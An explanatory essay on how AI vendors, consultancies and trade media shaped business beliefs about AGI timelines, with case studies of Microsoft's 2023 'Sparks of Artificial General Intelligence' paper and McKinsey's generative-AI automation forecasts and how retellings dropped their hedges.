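# How vendors and consultancies shaped business beliefs about AGI timelines

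## How AI forecasts reach business readers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Experts disagree about when it will arrive and, to some extent, about what would count as AGI. For most of AI's history, its timing was a question for researchers and a few philosophers. It became a business question too after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, because a company that expects machines to do most office work within five years has reason to hire, train and buy differently from one that expects the same in thirty.

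A timeline claim gives a date by which AGI, or some named level of AI ability, will arrive, or the probability that it will arrive by then. Business readers mostly get these claims second-hand. A claim typically starts in a research paper or a survey of researchers. A company leader repeats the result in an essay, a consultancy or analyst firm includes it in a report, and a publisher's commercial division repackages it in a sponsored briefing. A trade journalist writes about the report. Finally, someone in a strategy department puts the number on a slide for the board, usually without the definition or the error bars.

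Many claims skip steps on the way to business readers or start partway through. In autumn 2024, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei each published a widely read essay about the future of AI. Neither essay announced a product or disclosed a technical finding, as Barkett (2026) points out in *The Compulsory Imaginary*.

The businesses along the route make their money in different ways:

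| Producer | What it sells | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | AI models, chips, cloud computing or AI software | Companies, governments, consumers; investors buy its shares |
| Consultancy | Advice and project work | Senior management |
| Analyst firm | Assessments of technologies, conferences, some consulting | Organisations that buy technology, and vendors |
| Publisher's commercial division | Sponsored reports and briefings | The sponsor, often a vendor |
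| Trade news outlet | Subscriptions, advertising, events | Readers and advertisers |

The vendors in the table often gain from short timelines, but it is less clear that the analyst firm does. It can sell a cautious forecast as easily as a bold one, as long as its clients stay uncertain. Gartner, the best-known analyst firm, took in $6.5 billion in 2025, including $5.1 billion from the segment that sells research and advice, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It advises both technology vendors and their customers. Its executives told shareholders that AI offers long-term growth because clients will be navigating changes for many years.

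Marketers call much of this material thought leadership, meaning essays, reports and briefings that a firm publishes to show expertise and win business or influence. In Edelman and LinkedIn's *2024 B2B Thought Leadership Impact Report*, 54% of top executives reported spending an hour or more on it in an average week. The survey covered 3,484 executives worldwide, according to the Institute for Public Relations. The next edition surveyed nearly 2,000 professionals (Edelman, 2025), including "hidden buyers", people in departments such as finance or legal who can hold up a purchase. According to the summary in CustomerThink's *Thought Leadership or Brand*, 55% of hidden buyers used thought leadership to evaluate possible vendors. An IBM author interviewed in McKinsey's *Author Talks* said 88% of executives consume it.

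Everyone behind these surveys has a stake in the results. Edelman is a public relations firm, LinkedIn sells advertising to businesses, and the IBM author did his analysis partly to justify IBM's thought leadership work. The figures also cover business reading in general, so they show that companies can reach many business readers this way, but not how much AGI forecasting those readers see.

### What counts as AGI

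The definition above concerns cognitive tasks, but two others matter commercially. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It also describes a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and its investor Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Surveys of researchers often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher bar than most company definitions.

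The choice of definition can move the date of AGI by years, even for the same system. Suppose a company releases a system in January 2028 that does every kind of desk work as well as a skilled person, and earns $20 billion a year in profit from it. AGI arrives in January 2028 under the cognitive definition, and at the end of 2032 under the profit test if profits are counted cumulatively. Under the charter, the answer depends on how much supervision the system needs and whether desk work makes up most economically valuable work. If it doesn't, because of work such as nursing, building and repair, AGI won't arrive until robots improve.

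Hanna, a sociologist, and Bender, a linguist, take the loose definitions of AGI as a sign that the term is vague and serves whoever is raising money. They have a point about the incentives. But once a forecaster commits to a definition, it is clear enough to argue over, so it is useful for readers to ask for the definition along with the date.

### Three distinctions

Organisations usually adopt a technology some time after it becomes technically feasible, once they have budgeted for it, retrained staff and argued over who is responsible. Estimates of technical automation potential, the share of working time that existing technology could in theory automate, therefore don't measure adoption. In *The business of expectations*, the sociologists of technology Pollock and Williams (2010) describe a Gartner analyst rereading his old slides to more than 200 people at a conference for university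 IT staff. A slide from 1996 predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. About ten years after making the prediction, he asked who thought it had come true, and very few people raised their hands. Universities could teach online by then, but most had not made it mainstream.

The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The early tail is the period before that date in which the forecaster still sees some chance of arrival. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, or much later. A slide that listed "2028" and "2026" side by side would mix a median with an earliest plausible date. Early tails are still useful for planning. Companies insure against fires they do not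 expect, and a one-in-ten chance of AGI within a few years might well justify some preparation, though not the same preparation as an even chance.

The last distinction is between a forecast and a company's goal. A company that misses a goal has fallen behind schedule rather than made a forecasting error, and it may have set the goal high to motivate staff and attract investors. Company leaders often mix the two. When Altman predicted in January 2025 that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would soon join the workforce, he was also describing what his company intended to sell. He knew more than outsiders about what OpenAI could build, but he also had a stronger motive to be optimistic.

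### How a forecast can help to bring about its own subject

Sociologists have studied this mixture of prediction and promotion for some time, mostly in other technologies. The usual reference, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), treats statements about the future as "fundamentally generative", meaning that they attract money and allies, give people a shared idea of what to work on, and so help to shape the future they describe. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) recommends studying how people use predictions now to gather resources and manage uncertainty, instead of trying to predict the future.

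Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a promise–requirement cycle. In rough outline, someone proposes an attractive but vague possibility. Funders and engineers find reasons to take part, and in doing so turn the promise into specific requirements, with a budget and a project. The results support a new and somewhat more definite promise. They note that repeating the cycle may or may not close the gap between promise and product. They also describe hype–disappointment cycles, in which expectations grow until they suddenly stop coordinating anyone, and sometimes grow back later.

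The standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast is Moore's law, the 1960s prediction that microchips would keep growing in complexity and processing power at a geometric rate. Chip makers believed it and invested accordingly, which helped to make it true. But Pollock and Williams reject the idea that any vision will come true if enough trusted people repeat it, since the content of a prediction and the work behind it also matter. Moore's law, for instance, also depended on transistors being physically able to shrink. A prediction can also make itself less likely to come true. If governments acted on a warning that AGI is close, they might delay it.

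A short AGI timeline could attract capital to pay for chips and researchers. Better models would follow, making the timeline look more reasonable and attracting more capital. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, explicitly to fund AGI research. Readers can't judge from this whether a given forecast is right. A self-interested forecast may be accurate, and people acting on it may make it slightly more so.

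### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes a more hostile version of the argument. Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints, from deep hype, which promises a transformation of civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Nobody can check that promise in the present, so the excitement need never end. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine areas of uncertainty that sustain deep hype, including what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money. Timing matters a lot because promoters can seek investment now by presenting AGI as close, while keeping it distant enough that they don't have to explain why it hasn't arrived.

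This is a good description of the undated promises, such as limitless abundance or colonising the galaxy, but it fits the dated ones less well. Anyone can check Legg's date of 2028, or that of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in June 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030.

The paper also does not show whether AGI's promoters influenced investors or officials, because it does not measure what either group believed. It is a theoretical essay built on selected statements by those promoters. Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure, but does not test this, for example by comparing the dates that leaders gave before and after raising money. The paper also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible. If that is wrong, it misclassifies some ordinary promises as overpromising.

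Researchers disagree about that assumption, and Belsunces Gonçalves cites both sides. Some argue that current methods, particularly large language models, cannot reach AGI, while the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that such models are already AGI.

### What would show that a forecast had influence

People often say that vendors or consultants "shaped the debate" on AGI. There are four different things they could mean, each harder to show than the one before:

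1. Exposure: the person met the claim. Readership figures and attendance lists can establish this.
2. Citation: the person repeated the claim in a speech, a strategy paper or a bill.
3. Changed belief: the person came to think something different because of it. Showing this takes a measurement before and after, or a comparison with similar people who never saw the claim.
4. Changed action: an organisation bought, hired or legislated differently from how it otherwise would have.

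Most documented cases involving AGI timelines show only that someone cited a forecast. Citation is weak evidence of changed belief, because people look for respectable numbers to support what they have already decided. Barkett, who uses close reading to analyse how the Altman and Amodei essays are built, says the method cannot establish whether their readers were persuaded. Studies of news framing examine how coverage selects its sources and emphasis, but they do not by themselves show what readers did next.

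Evidence for the later steps exists elsewhere, but it takes a long time to collect. Pollock and Williams studied an English local council as it chose a customer management system, and one of them spent almost a year inside the council. Its favourite supplier was a young company, and staff asked Gartner about it. A Gartner analyst replied that neither he nor two American colleagues had heard of the company, and advised that its proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The IT manager circulated notes of the exchange. Another Gartner analyst later met the supplier, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into its obscurity. By then some of the team had turned against the supplier and were gathering support to reject it. The council soon dropped it. This is good evidence of influence on a purchase because it includes a date, a document and a decision. However,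 Gartner had given the team two opinions, and the members who wanted to reject the supplier had good reason to remember the first.

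## Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" paper

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, a team of fourteen led by Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper based on tests of an early version of the model (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023). They wrote that one could reasonably see GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Strictly speaking, this was a claim about what GPT-4 could already do, not about timelines, but many business readers met it in articles that made AGI sound close.

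### How the team tested GPT-4

Microsoft's researchers first saw GPT-4 in September 2022, when it was still secret. Several were sceptical, according to *Greetings, People Of Earth*, an episode of the radio programme This American Life. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, went into the first demonstration worried about how much the company was spending on the technology. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician, thought that language models were bluffing and that better ones would just bluff for longer. A limited number of staff signed non-disclosure agreements to get access, and a small group met every Friday to compare results.

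The team distrusted standard benchmarks, for reasons Bubeck gave on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast in 2023. The test questions might have been in GPT-4's training data, and most benchmarks were too easy for it. Exams written for people also don't test some abilities that people are assumed to have, such as remembering today what happened yesterday. So the researchers made up new tasks and judged the answers themselves.

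One task in the paper was to find a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Bubeck wanted a problem that nobody had posted online. The older ChatGPT model suggested standing the bottle on a flat surface, balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail, which is impossible. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat on a table and arranging the eggs on it in three rows of three, spaced out to spread the weight. The laptop would go on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop, and the nail on the bottle cap, point up.

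The eggs are the hard part because they are fragile and round. They need a wide base and something flat and rigid to spread any load placed on them. GPT-4's arrangement provides both, though the eggs might still roll in practice. The contrast with ChatGPT is striking, but one answer to one question doesn't show how often GPT-4 would solve similar problems with other objects.

In a better-designed test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that mathematicians use for diagrams, and got a crude but recognisable one. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that the model had memorised a unicorn drawing, so the team deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add a horn. It put the horn on the head, and a memorised drawing would have been little help with that. Lee's favourite test did less to rule out memorisation.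 He asked where two men would expect to find a cat after one of them had moved it while the other was away. Psychologists have used similar puzzles for decades, and the training data probably included some.

### What the team claimed

The abstract gives no date for AGI. Bubeck didn't give one in the podcast either, where he said it was unclear whether AI would keep accelerating. The team also wrote that further progress might require "a new paradigm that moves beyond next-word prediction", the method behind GPT-4.

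The paper's definition of AGI was demanding. Clark (2023) quotes it in *Artificial General Intelligence remains a distant dream despite LLM boom* as referring to systems with broad capabilities, "including reasoning, planning, and the ability to learn from experience", at or above human level. Yet Bubeck said in the podcast that GPT-4 could not plan ahead. If he asked it which digit to change in a sum to get a particular result, it guessed and then defended the guess. It remembered nothing from one session to the next, and users could not easily teach it new concepts. It also made things up, including the location of a McDonald's at Seattle's airport. By the team's own account, the system they called an "incomplete" AGI lacked planning and the ability to learn from experience, two of the three abilities named in their definition.

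Bubeck accepted the interviewer's label of "lowercase" AGI for GPT-4, and said he would upgrade it to uppercase if it had memory and could learn. He told This American Life that the unicorn had made him feel "we were on a new path", not that "we had arrived somewhere".

Microsoft had a large commercial interest in customers and investors believing the paper. It had put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, according to Clark, and was building GPT-4 into its Bing search engine to compete with Google. Some of the paper's observations came out of that work on Bing. The researchers may well have been sincere, and Lee's early doubts suggest that they were.

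### How AGI came to sound close

The first trade reports were fairly careful. Tech Newsday repeated the team's description of GPT-4 as "only a first step" towards more general systems. BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) covered the model's errors, warned of possible bias because of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and quoted Altman, who had just said that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI". Its headline was less careful, because the image of a lit fuse suggested that AGI would arrive soon, which nothing in the paper supported.

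On 16 May the New York Times reported on the paper, and Khaleej Times reprinted the article. The reporter described the paper as arguing that GPT-4 was a step toward AGI, gave critics plenty of space, and put Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI at $13 billion.

Business outlets then retold the Times story. *Microsoft's 'General Artificial Intelligence' Claims Spark Debate*, from the payments and commerce site PYMNTS, opens by reporting that Microsoft says its AI "can reason the way humans do," although Bubeck had said in March that GPT-4's intelligence was "clearly not human-like." The article turns the step toward AGI into a system that "demonstrates" AGI, which it defines as a machine that can do anything the brain can do. It quotes the critics, but also says the debate comes as AI "capabilities" promise to transform business operations. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4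 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* combines "sparks" from the paper's title with "human-level performance" from its abstract, which called GPT-4 "strikingly close" to that level on the tasks the team tried.

In August, Griffin (2023), in *New Microsoft paper claims GPT-4 shows “Sparks of AGI”*, an article from a futurist consultancy, wrote that "the company now claims" GPT-4 is an early form of AGI. Griffin attributed the researchers' claim to Microsoft and dropped their hedge that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as" an early form of AGI. Griffin also wrote that the paper had come out "on Wednesday", though it was five months old.

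| | Who makes the claim | What GPT-4 is |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, March | Researchers | Something one could reasonably view as an early, incomplete AGI |
| New York Times, May | Researchers | A step toward AGI |
| PYMNTS, May | Microsoft | A system that demonstrates AGI |
| Griffin, August | Microsoft | An early form of AGI |

None of these articles added a date, but they still made AGI sound near, because people who hear that an early version of something exists tend to expect the finished version fairly soon. The journalists don't deserve all the blame, since Microsoft's team chose the word "early".

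It is hard to tell how much the paper affected beliefs about timing, because GPT-4 was on sale and people could try it themselves. George Siemens, a professor at the University of South Australia, complained in April 2023 that the paper had "added to the hype". But in *Has GPT-4 really passed the startling threshold of human-level artificial intelligence?*, he said the model's usefulness, its exam results and the speed of improvement gave the impression that AGI was near. In May the Yale economist Jason Abaluck tweeted that anyone who doubted AGI was "coming soon" should explain why they knew better than expert AI researchers. He may have had the paper in mind, but the tweet, as Clark quotes it, doesn't mention it. The clearest change in behaviour was at Microsoft, which reorganised parts of its research labs to include several groups working on the idea of AGI, one of them under Bubeck,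 though the model probably influenced that change more than the paper did.

### Objections

The day after the paper came out, the psychologist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called it a press release "masquerading as science." One of his two main arguments was that the claim was too vague to be wrong, since someone could also call a calculator or Siri an early and incomplete AGI. This argument is stronger against the wording than against the evidence. The team had been impressed by the system's breadth, and no calculator can write software, discuss a legal problem and draw a unicorn.

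His other argument, about secrecy, is harder to answer. OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's design nor its training data. The team's method depended on asking questions that the model had not seen, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that there were no TikZ unicorns online, but he said this without inspecting the training data.

The results were even harder to check because the team had used a version of the model that OpenAI had not yet tuned to avoid harmful content, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. An outsider who repeated a test and got a worse answer could not tell whether the original result was a fluke or the public model was weaker. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the Times that big companies were "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches", and noted that the team admitted in their introduction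 that their approach was subjective and informal. Bubeck and Lee told the same newspaper that they chose the title because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

Four computer scientists at Delft University of Technology made a more technical challenge in *Against Spurious Sparks* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI researchers were too quick to see human qualities in their models. Their experiments respond to a different paper, in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that language models had learned maps of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark had used a linear probe, a simple statistical model that estimates a quantity from the numbers inside a network. Their probe could predict a place's location from the network's internal response to its name.

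Altmeyer and colleagues showed how little this need mean:

1. They took a list of places with their latitudes and longitudes, and blurred the coordinates with random noise.
2. They added many columns of irrelevant random numbers.
3. They passed everything through a small neural network with random settings, which they never trained.
4. They fitted a linear probe to the network's internal numbers for some of the places, and used it to predict the coordinates of the rest.

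The predictions formed a rough but recognisable world map, even though the network had learned nothing. It had scrambled information that the researchers had put in, and the probe unscrambled some of it. In another experiment, the researchers probed a language model trained on statements by US central bankers and could predict inflation from its internal numbers. The probe also predicted higher inflation when they gave the model sentences about rising numbers of birds. The conference version, *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024), concludes that meaningful patterns inside a model are not evidence of AGI, because much simpler models contain them too.

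This is a good argument against reading too much into probes, but it doesn't refute the tests on GPT-4. Bubeck's team judged the model by its answers, and an untrained network can't explain how to stack eggs. The Delft group's review of psychological research is more relevant. People look for evidence that confirms what they suspect, and they see minds in things that behave a little like people. The group therefore asked for severe tests that go beyond "the display of surprise", and surprise features heavily in the Microsoft team's accounts of their work. A severe version of the stacking test might use a hundred problems, a marking scheme fixed in advance, and markers who didn't know which answers came from people. The team would then report every failure.

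### The case for the paper

Bubeck's team could fairly reply that the usual rigorous methods had stopped working. A benchmark score means little if the model may have memorised the benchmark, so it was reasonable to start with an exploratory study using new questions. The team put the same questions to ChatGPT, which shows that fluency alone didn't impress them, and they reported GPT-4's failures at length.

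"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" based its case mainly on GPT-4's generality. Earlier AI systems did one thing, such as playing Go or recognising cats. GPT-4 could work across mathematics, programming, medicine and law without special training for each task. Sébastien Bubeck, the paper's lead author, thought critics were holding it to a standard that people don't meet. He said humans are neither good at everything nor optimal at anything, yet we still call them generally intelligent. If "general" is the important word in AGI, then GPT-4 was an important change, and a team that had spent months with it had good reason to tell people.

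### Three years later

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct later evidence about GPT-4. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Marcus was a co-author.

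In another group's tests, GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned patterns. This counts against the Microsoft team's claim that it could solve "novel and difficult tasks", but not decisively, because the team had used a stronger, unreleased version and the two groups set different problems. The groups agree on memory. GPT-4 scored zero for storing new information, as Bubeck's 2023 remarks would suggest, and so did GPT-5.

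Bubeck's guesses about later systems have held up well. In the podcast he said that GPT-4 couldn't discover new mathematics but that a successor plausibly might, and he imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One of its internal models generated the proof, and a second model formalised and checked it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

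Some people now say that AGI has arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes four academics who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Marcus made much the same complaint in 2023.

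What Astra can do in 2026 bears on the word "early", which is partly a claim about what GPT-4 would lead to, but it doesn't change what GPT-4 could do in 2023. If developers reach AGI by building on models like GPT-4, or already have, then the team was right to call GPT-4 an early version, although nobody outside the two companies could check the team's evidence.

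## McKinsey's 2023 forecast of human-level performance

Microsoft's researchers made AGI sound close without giving a date. Three months later, in June 2023, the consultancy McKinsey published *The economic potential of generative AI*, which gave business readers many dates, though none for AGI. Many executives were still working out what to do about ChatGPT and other generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code. McKinsey estimated when technology might match people at particular abilities, such as reasoning or understanding language, and when employers might have automated half of the work that people do today.

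### How the model works

The automation dates come from an economic model that the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the firm's research arm, built in 2017 and updated for the report. It covers 47 countries with about 80% of the world's employment, and has six steps:

1. MGI split about 850 occupations into roughly 2,100 work activities, such as "communicating with others about operational plans or activities".
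2. For each activity, it worked out which of 18 capabilities a worker needs, and at what level. The capabilities include logical reasoning, understanding language, sensing other people's emotions and fine motor control.
3. It surveyed experts on when technology would perform each capability as well as the median person, and as well as the top quarter of people.
4. It added time for someone to turn those capabilities into a product that performs the activity.
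5. It compared the product's cost with local wages, and assumed that employers would start to adopt it once it was no more expensive than a worker.
6. It spread adoption over the following 8 to 27 years, based on how long earlier technologies took.

An early scenario combines the fast assumptions and a late scenario combines the slow ones.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Marking student essays needs three capabilities, and experts expect technology to acquire the last of them in 2025. A software company then takes three years to build a reliable marking tool, and from the start the tool costs less than an American lecturer's time. Adoption in the United States begins in 2028 and finishes in 2036 on the fastest curve or 2055 on the slowest. In a country with lower wages, the tool might not undercut lecturers until 2038, and adoption would then finish ten years later on either curve.

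The choice of adoption curve changes the final date by 19 years in this example, so even a large change in expert opinion about AI can have a modest effect on that date. The real model behaved similarly. Between 2017 and 2023, the median date for understanding natural language moved about thirty years earlier, from 2055 to 2025, according to McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?*, a later collection of charts. The date for automating half of all work moved only eight years earlier, partly because generative AI had done much less for physical work.

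### Half of all working time by 2045

In MGI's 2017 scenarios, employers would automate half of working time at some point between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. The 2023 update moved the range to between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. McKinsey called this "an acceleration of roughly a decade", which is somewhat generous, since the early date moved by five years, the midpoint by eight and the late date by ten.

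The word "midpoint" is more likely to mislead. The year 2045 is halfway between 2030 and 2060, but readers may take it for a median. McKinsey did not attach probabilities to its scenarios, so readers can't tell whether it considered an earlier date as likely as a later one.

The gap between the early and late scenarios also narrowed, from 35 years to 30. McKinsey noted a similar narrowing in the experts' dates for technical capabilities and took it as a sign of greater confidence. Greater confidence was odd at this point, because the experts had just moved one of their dates by 30 years, which suggests that their estimates can be wrong by about that much. However, they had some reason for it, since by 2023 they could try out several of the capabilities in GPT-4.

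### What "60 to 70 percent" means

The report's other well-known estimate is that generative AI and other existing technologies could automate activities that take up 60 to 70 percent of employees' time. This figure is the technical automation potential, calculated from only the first three steps of the model with capabilities held at their current level. A capability counts even if it exists only in a laboratory. The figure leaves out the time needed to build products, their cost and the pace of adoption.

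McKinsey expected a long delay between technology being able to automate work and employers using it to do so. In 2017, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that existing technology could automate about half of working time, but its midpoint estimate for when employers would actually automate that much was 36 years away. In 2023, it put the technical potential well above half, and the midpoint was still 22 years away. In the midpoint scenario, only a quarter to a third of work activities would change in the following decade.

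The 60 to 70 percent figure is a share of working hours, so it also doesn't show how many jobs will be lost. If software does half of an accountant's tasks, her employer might dismiss her, give her twice as many clients, or ask her to check the software's work.

### The experts and the limits

Every date in the report depends partly on the experts, but the main text does not state how many there were, who employed them or how far they disagreed. These details matter because AI researchers' forecasts of HLMI differ by decades, and a panel of AI developers might give different dates from a panel of labour economists. An academic survey would normally report its sample, response rate and questions.

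McKinsey was more open about the model's other limits. It warned that the scenarios cover a wide range of outcomes, and that the pace would depend on decisions about investment, deployment and regulation. It also said that automation could raise productivity growth by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year only if workers moved into other activities at least as productive as their old ones. The model also estimates only when machines could do the work people do today, so it leaves out tasks that don't exist yet.

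### From "could" to "will"

In its caption for the chart of capability dates, McKinsey wrote cautiously that technology "could achieve human-level performance in some technical capabilities" sooner than experts had previously thought. In a later collection, McKinsey put the same chart under the heading "The road to human-level performance just got shorter". Below it, McKinsey wrote that generative AI "will perform at a median level of human performance" by 2030 for most of the capabilities shown, and would compete with the top quarter of people on "any and all of these tasks before 2040".

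"Most" is probably a fair description of the chart, but "will" is too certain for a survey with early and late dates. The chart covers only eleven of the model's 18 capabilities, and none of the physical ones. McKinsey added that some dates were 40 years earlier than experts had previously thought. The largest change among the median dates is 30 years, so the 40 may refer to the top quarter.

Press versions of the automation forecast varied a lot. The World Economic Forum (2023) ran McKinsey's summary almost unchanged, down to the words "our updated adoption scenarios". Allwork.Space, a site about workplaces, kept the range and the midpoint, and added a caveat to the 60 to 70 percent. The Hindu, DailyAI's *McKinsey releases special report on generative AI* (2023), the technology site OODA Loop and the cryptocurrency site CoinGeek all changed something:

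| Version | Claim about half of today's work | Change |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's report | "Could be automated" between 2030 and 2060, midpoint 2045 | |
| World Economic Forum | The same | None |
| The Hindu | McKinsey "predicted" that it could happen "using generative AI" | Other technologies dropped |
| OODA Loop | Generative AI may "fully automate" it "in just 22 years" | Midpoint comes first, range later |
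| DailyAI | "Will be automated" between 2030 and 2060 | Possibility became prediction |
| CoinGeek | Generative AI will automate "over half" by 2045 | Midpoint became deadline |

DailyAI's article had already dropped the "could" on the day the report appeared. It also gave the end of the old range as 2075 instead of 2070. McKinsey's staff kept the hedge when they wrote for a general audience in the magazine Fast Company, saying that the scenarios "suggest" half of today's activities could be automated.

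### Why this was not an AGI forecast

McKinsey forecast when technology would reach human-level performance in individual abilities and when existing work tasks would be automated. It did not estimate when a single system would match people across most or all cognitive work. Widespread automation does not require such a system, since a company could automate half of its employees' working time with a hundred unrelated narrow tools. A laboratory could also build AGI years before most employers used it.

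The distinction is easy to miss, because a reader who hears that AI will rival the top quarter of people at "any and all" of a list of mental abilities before 2040 will reasonably think of AGI. Yet McKinsey told executives in a separate explainer, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, that most researchers "believe we are decades away from realizing AGI". The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since the forecast gives the views of McKinsey's experts on business tasks while the explainer summarises the opinions of researchers, and 2040 was itself 17 years away in 2023. But an executive could have taken quite different planning dates from McKinsey, depending on which page she read.

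### Hamel and Zanini's critique

In July 2026, Gary Hamel, a visiting professor at Oxford's business school, and Michele Zanini, director of the Management Lab, criticized the McKinsey report in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*. They put the 60 to 70 percent figure first in a list of alarming job forecasts and argued that people keep confusing exposure to AI with replacement by it. Their best evidence comes from the Economic Innovation Group, which ranked American workers by exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points among the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points among the least exposed.

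Hamel and Zanini are right about exposure, but this part of their critique applies much better to retellings of McKinsey's report than to the report itself, which had made the same distinction. One of its headings is "Automation potential has accelerated, but adoption to lag". Both sides later used radiologists as an example. Hamel and Zanini recall the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, and point to the current shortage of them. McKinsey's researchers wrote in 2025 that the number of American radiologists had grown by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024, while AI improved.

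Hamel and Zanini's second argument is that the productivity data don't support McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year across 63 uses. Slow results in the first three years can't refute a model with a midpoint in 2045. But they also cite the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, which put AI's contribution to productivity growth in 2025 at 0.01 percentage points, well below McKinsey's range for generative AI of 0.1 to 0.6 points a year through 2040. The two groups measured productivity differently, and McKinsey's figure is an average over a period in which adoption would start slowly. Still, if the contribution stays near 0.01 for several more years, even the bottom of McKinsey's range will be hard to reach.

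Finally, Hamel and Zanini argue that people with a financial or reputational interest in AI tend to exaggerate its effects. McKinsey has such an interest because it sells AI consulting through its QuantumBlack division. MGI takes no outside commissions, but McKinsey's partners fund all of its work. How that interest affects the forecasts is less obvious. According to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*, the firm concluded in 2026 that AI's "sustained impact on performance is elusive" because most companies speed up existing work without redesigning it. That finding is sceptical, but it also gives companies a reason to hire consultants. McKinsey was meanwhile aiming to have as many AI agents as human consultants, 40,000 of each, by the end of the year.

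The best defence of the 2023 report is that it gave readers enough information to avoid the mistakes others made with it. McKinsey separated what technology could do from what employers would do, published a thirty-year range, and printed its old forecast next to the new one. Few company leaders who forecast AGI have done as much. The defence is weaker for the chart collection, because McKinsey's own staff removed the hedge there.

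### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar et al., November 2025) estimated that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours, with software agents accounting for 44% and robots for 13%. This is lower than McKinsey's 2023 figure of 60% to 70% mostly because the report displays a different scenario. The 57% comes from the late scenario of expert estimates. A note under the chart gives 65% for the early scenario, and an endnote gives a global early-scenario figure that is still 60% to 70%. The 2026 European edition (McKinsey Global Institute, 2026) also displays the late scenario and gives the higher range only in a note.

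This time McKinsey put its caveats on the first page of findings, where Yee and colleagues wrote that the figure "is not a forecast of job losses" and that adoption might take decades. Lichtenberg (2025) repeated this in Fortune, in *McKinsey explains why AI won’t take your job*. The human resources press was less careful, with HRreview running the headline *AI could replace half of jobs, report warns*. Robotics & Automation News (2025) quoted the caveat, but under the subheading "57 percent of work hours, 40 percent of jobs". About 40% of American jobs are in the occupations McKinsey considered most automatable, which include law and office administration, but it expected people to keep guiding and checking the work in them.

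McKinsey's adoption dates seem to have moved earlier. *Skills reset for the AI age* estimates that roughly a quarter to a third of work hours could be automated in the next five years under its midpoint scenario. The 2023 report projected a similar share over ten years. However, the later figure comes from research on the United States, and McKinsey had always expected rich countries to automate first because their wages are higher.

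In the latest version, *Workforce in motion*, published in September, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) modelled the US labour market to 2035. In their base case, automation reduces the demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs, while growth elsewhere creates more than 40 million. About 11 million people might have to change occupation (6 million to 16 million, depending on the pace of adoption). A footnote describes the job figures as "model outputs".

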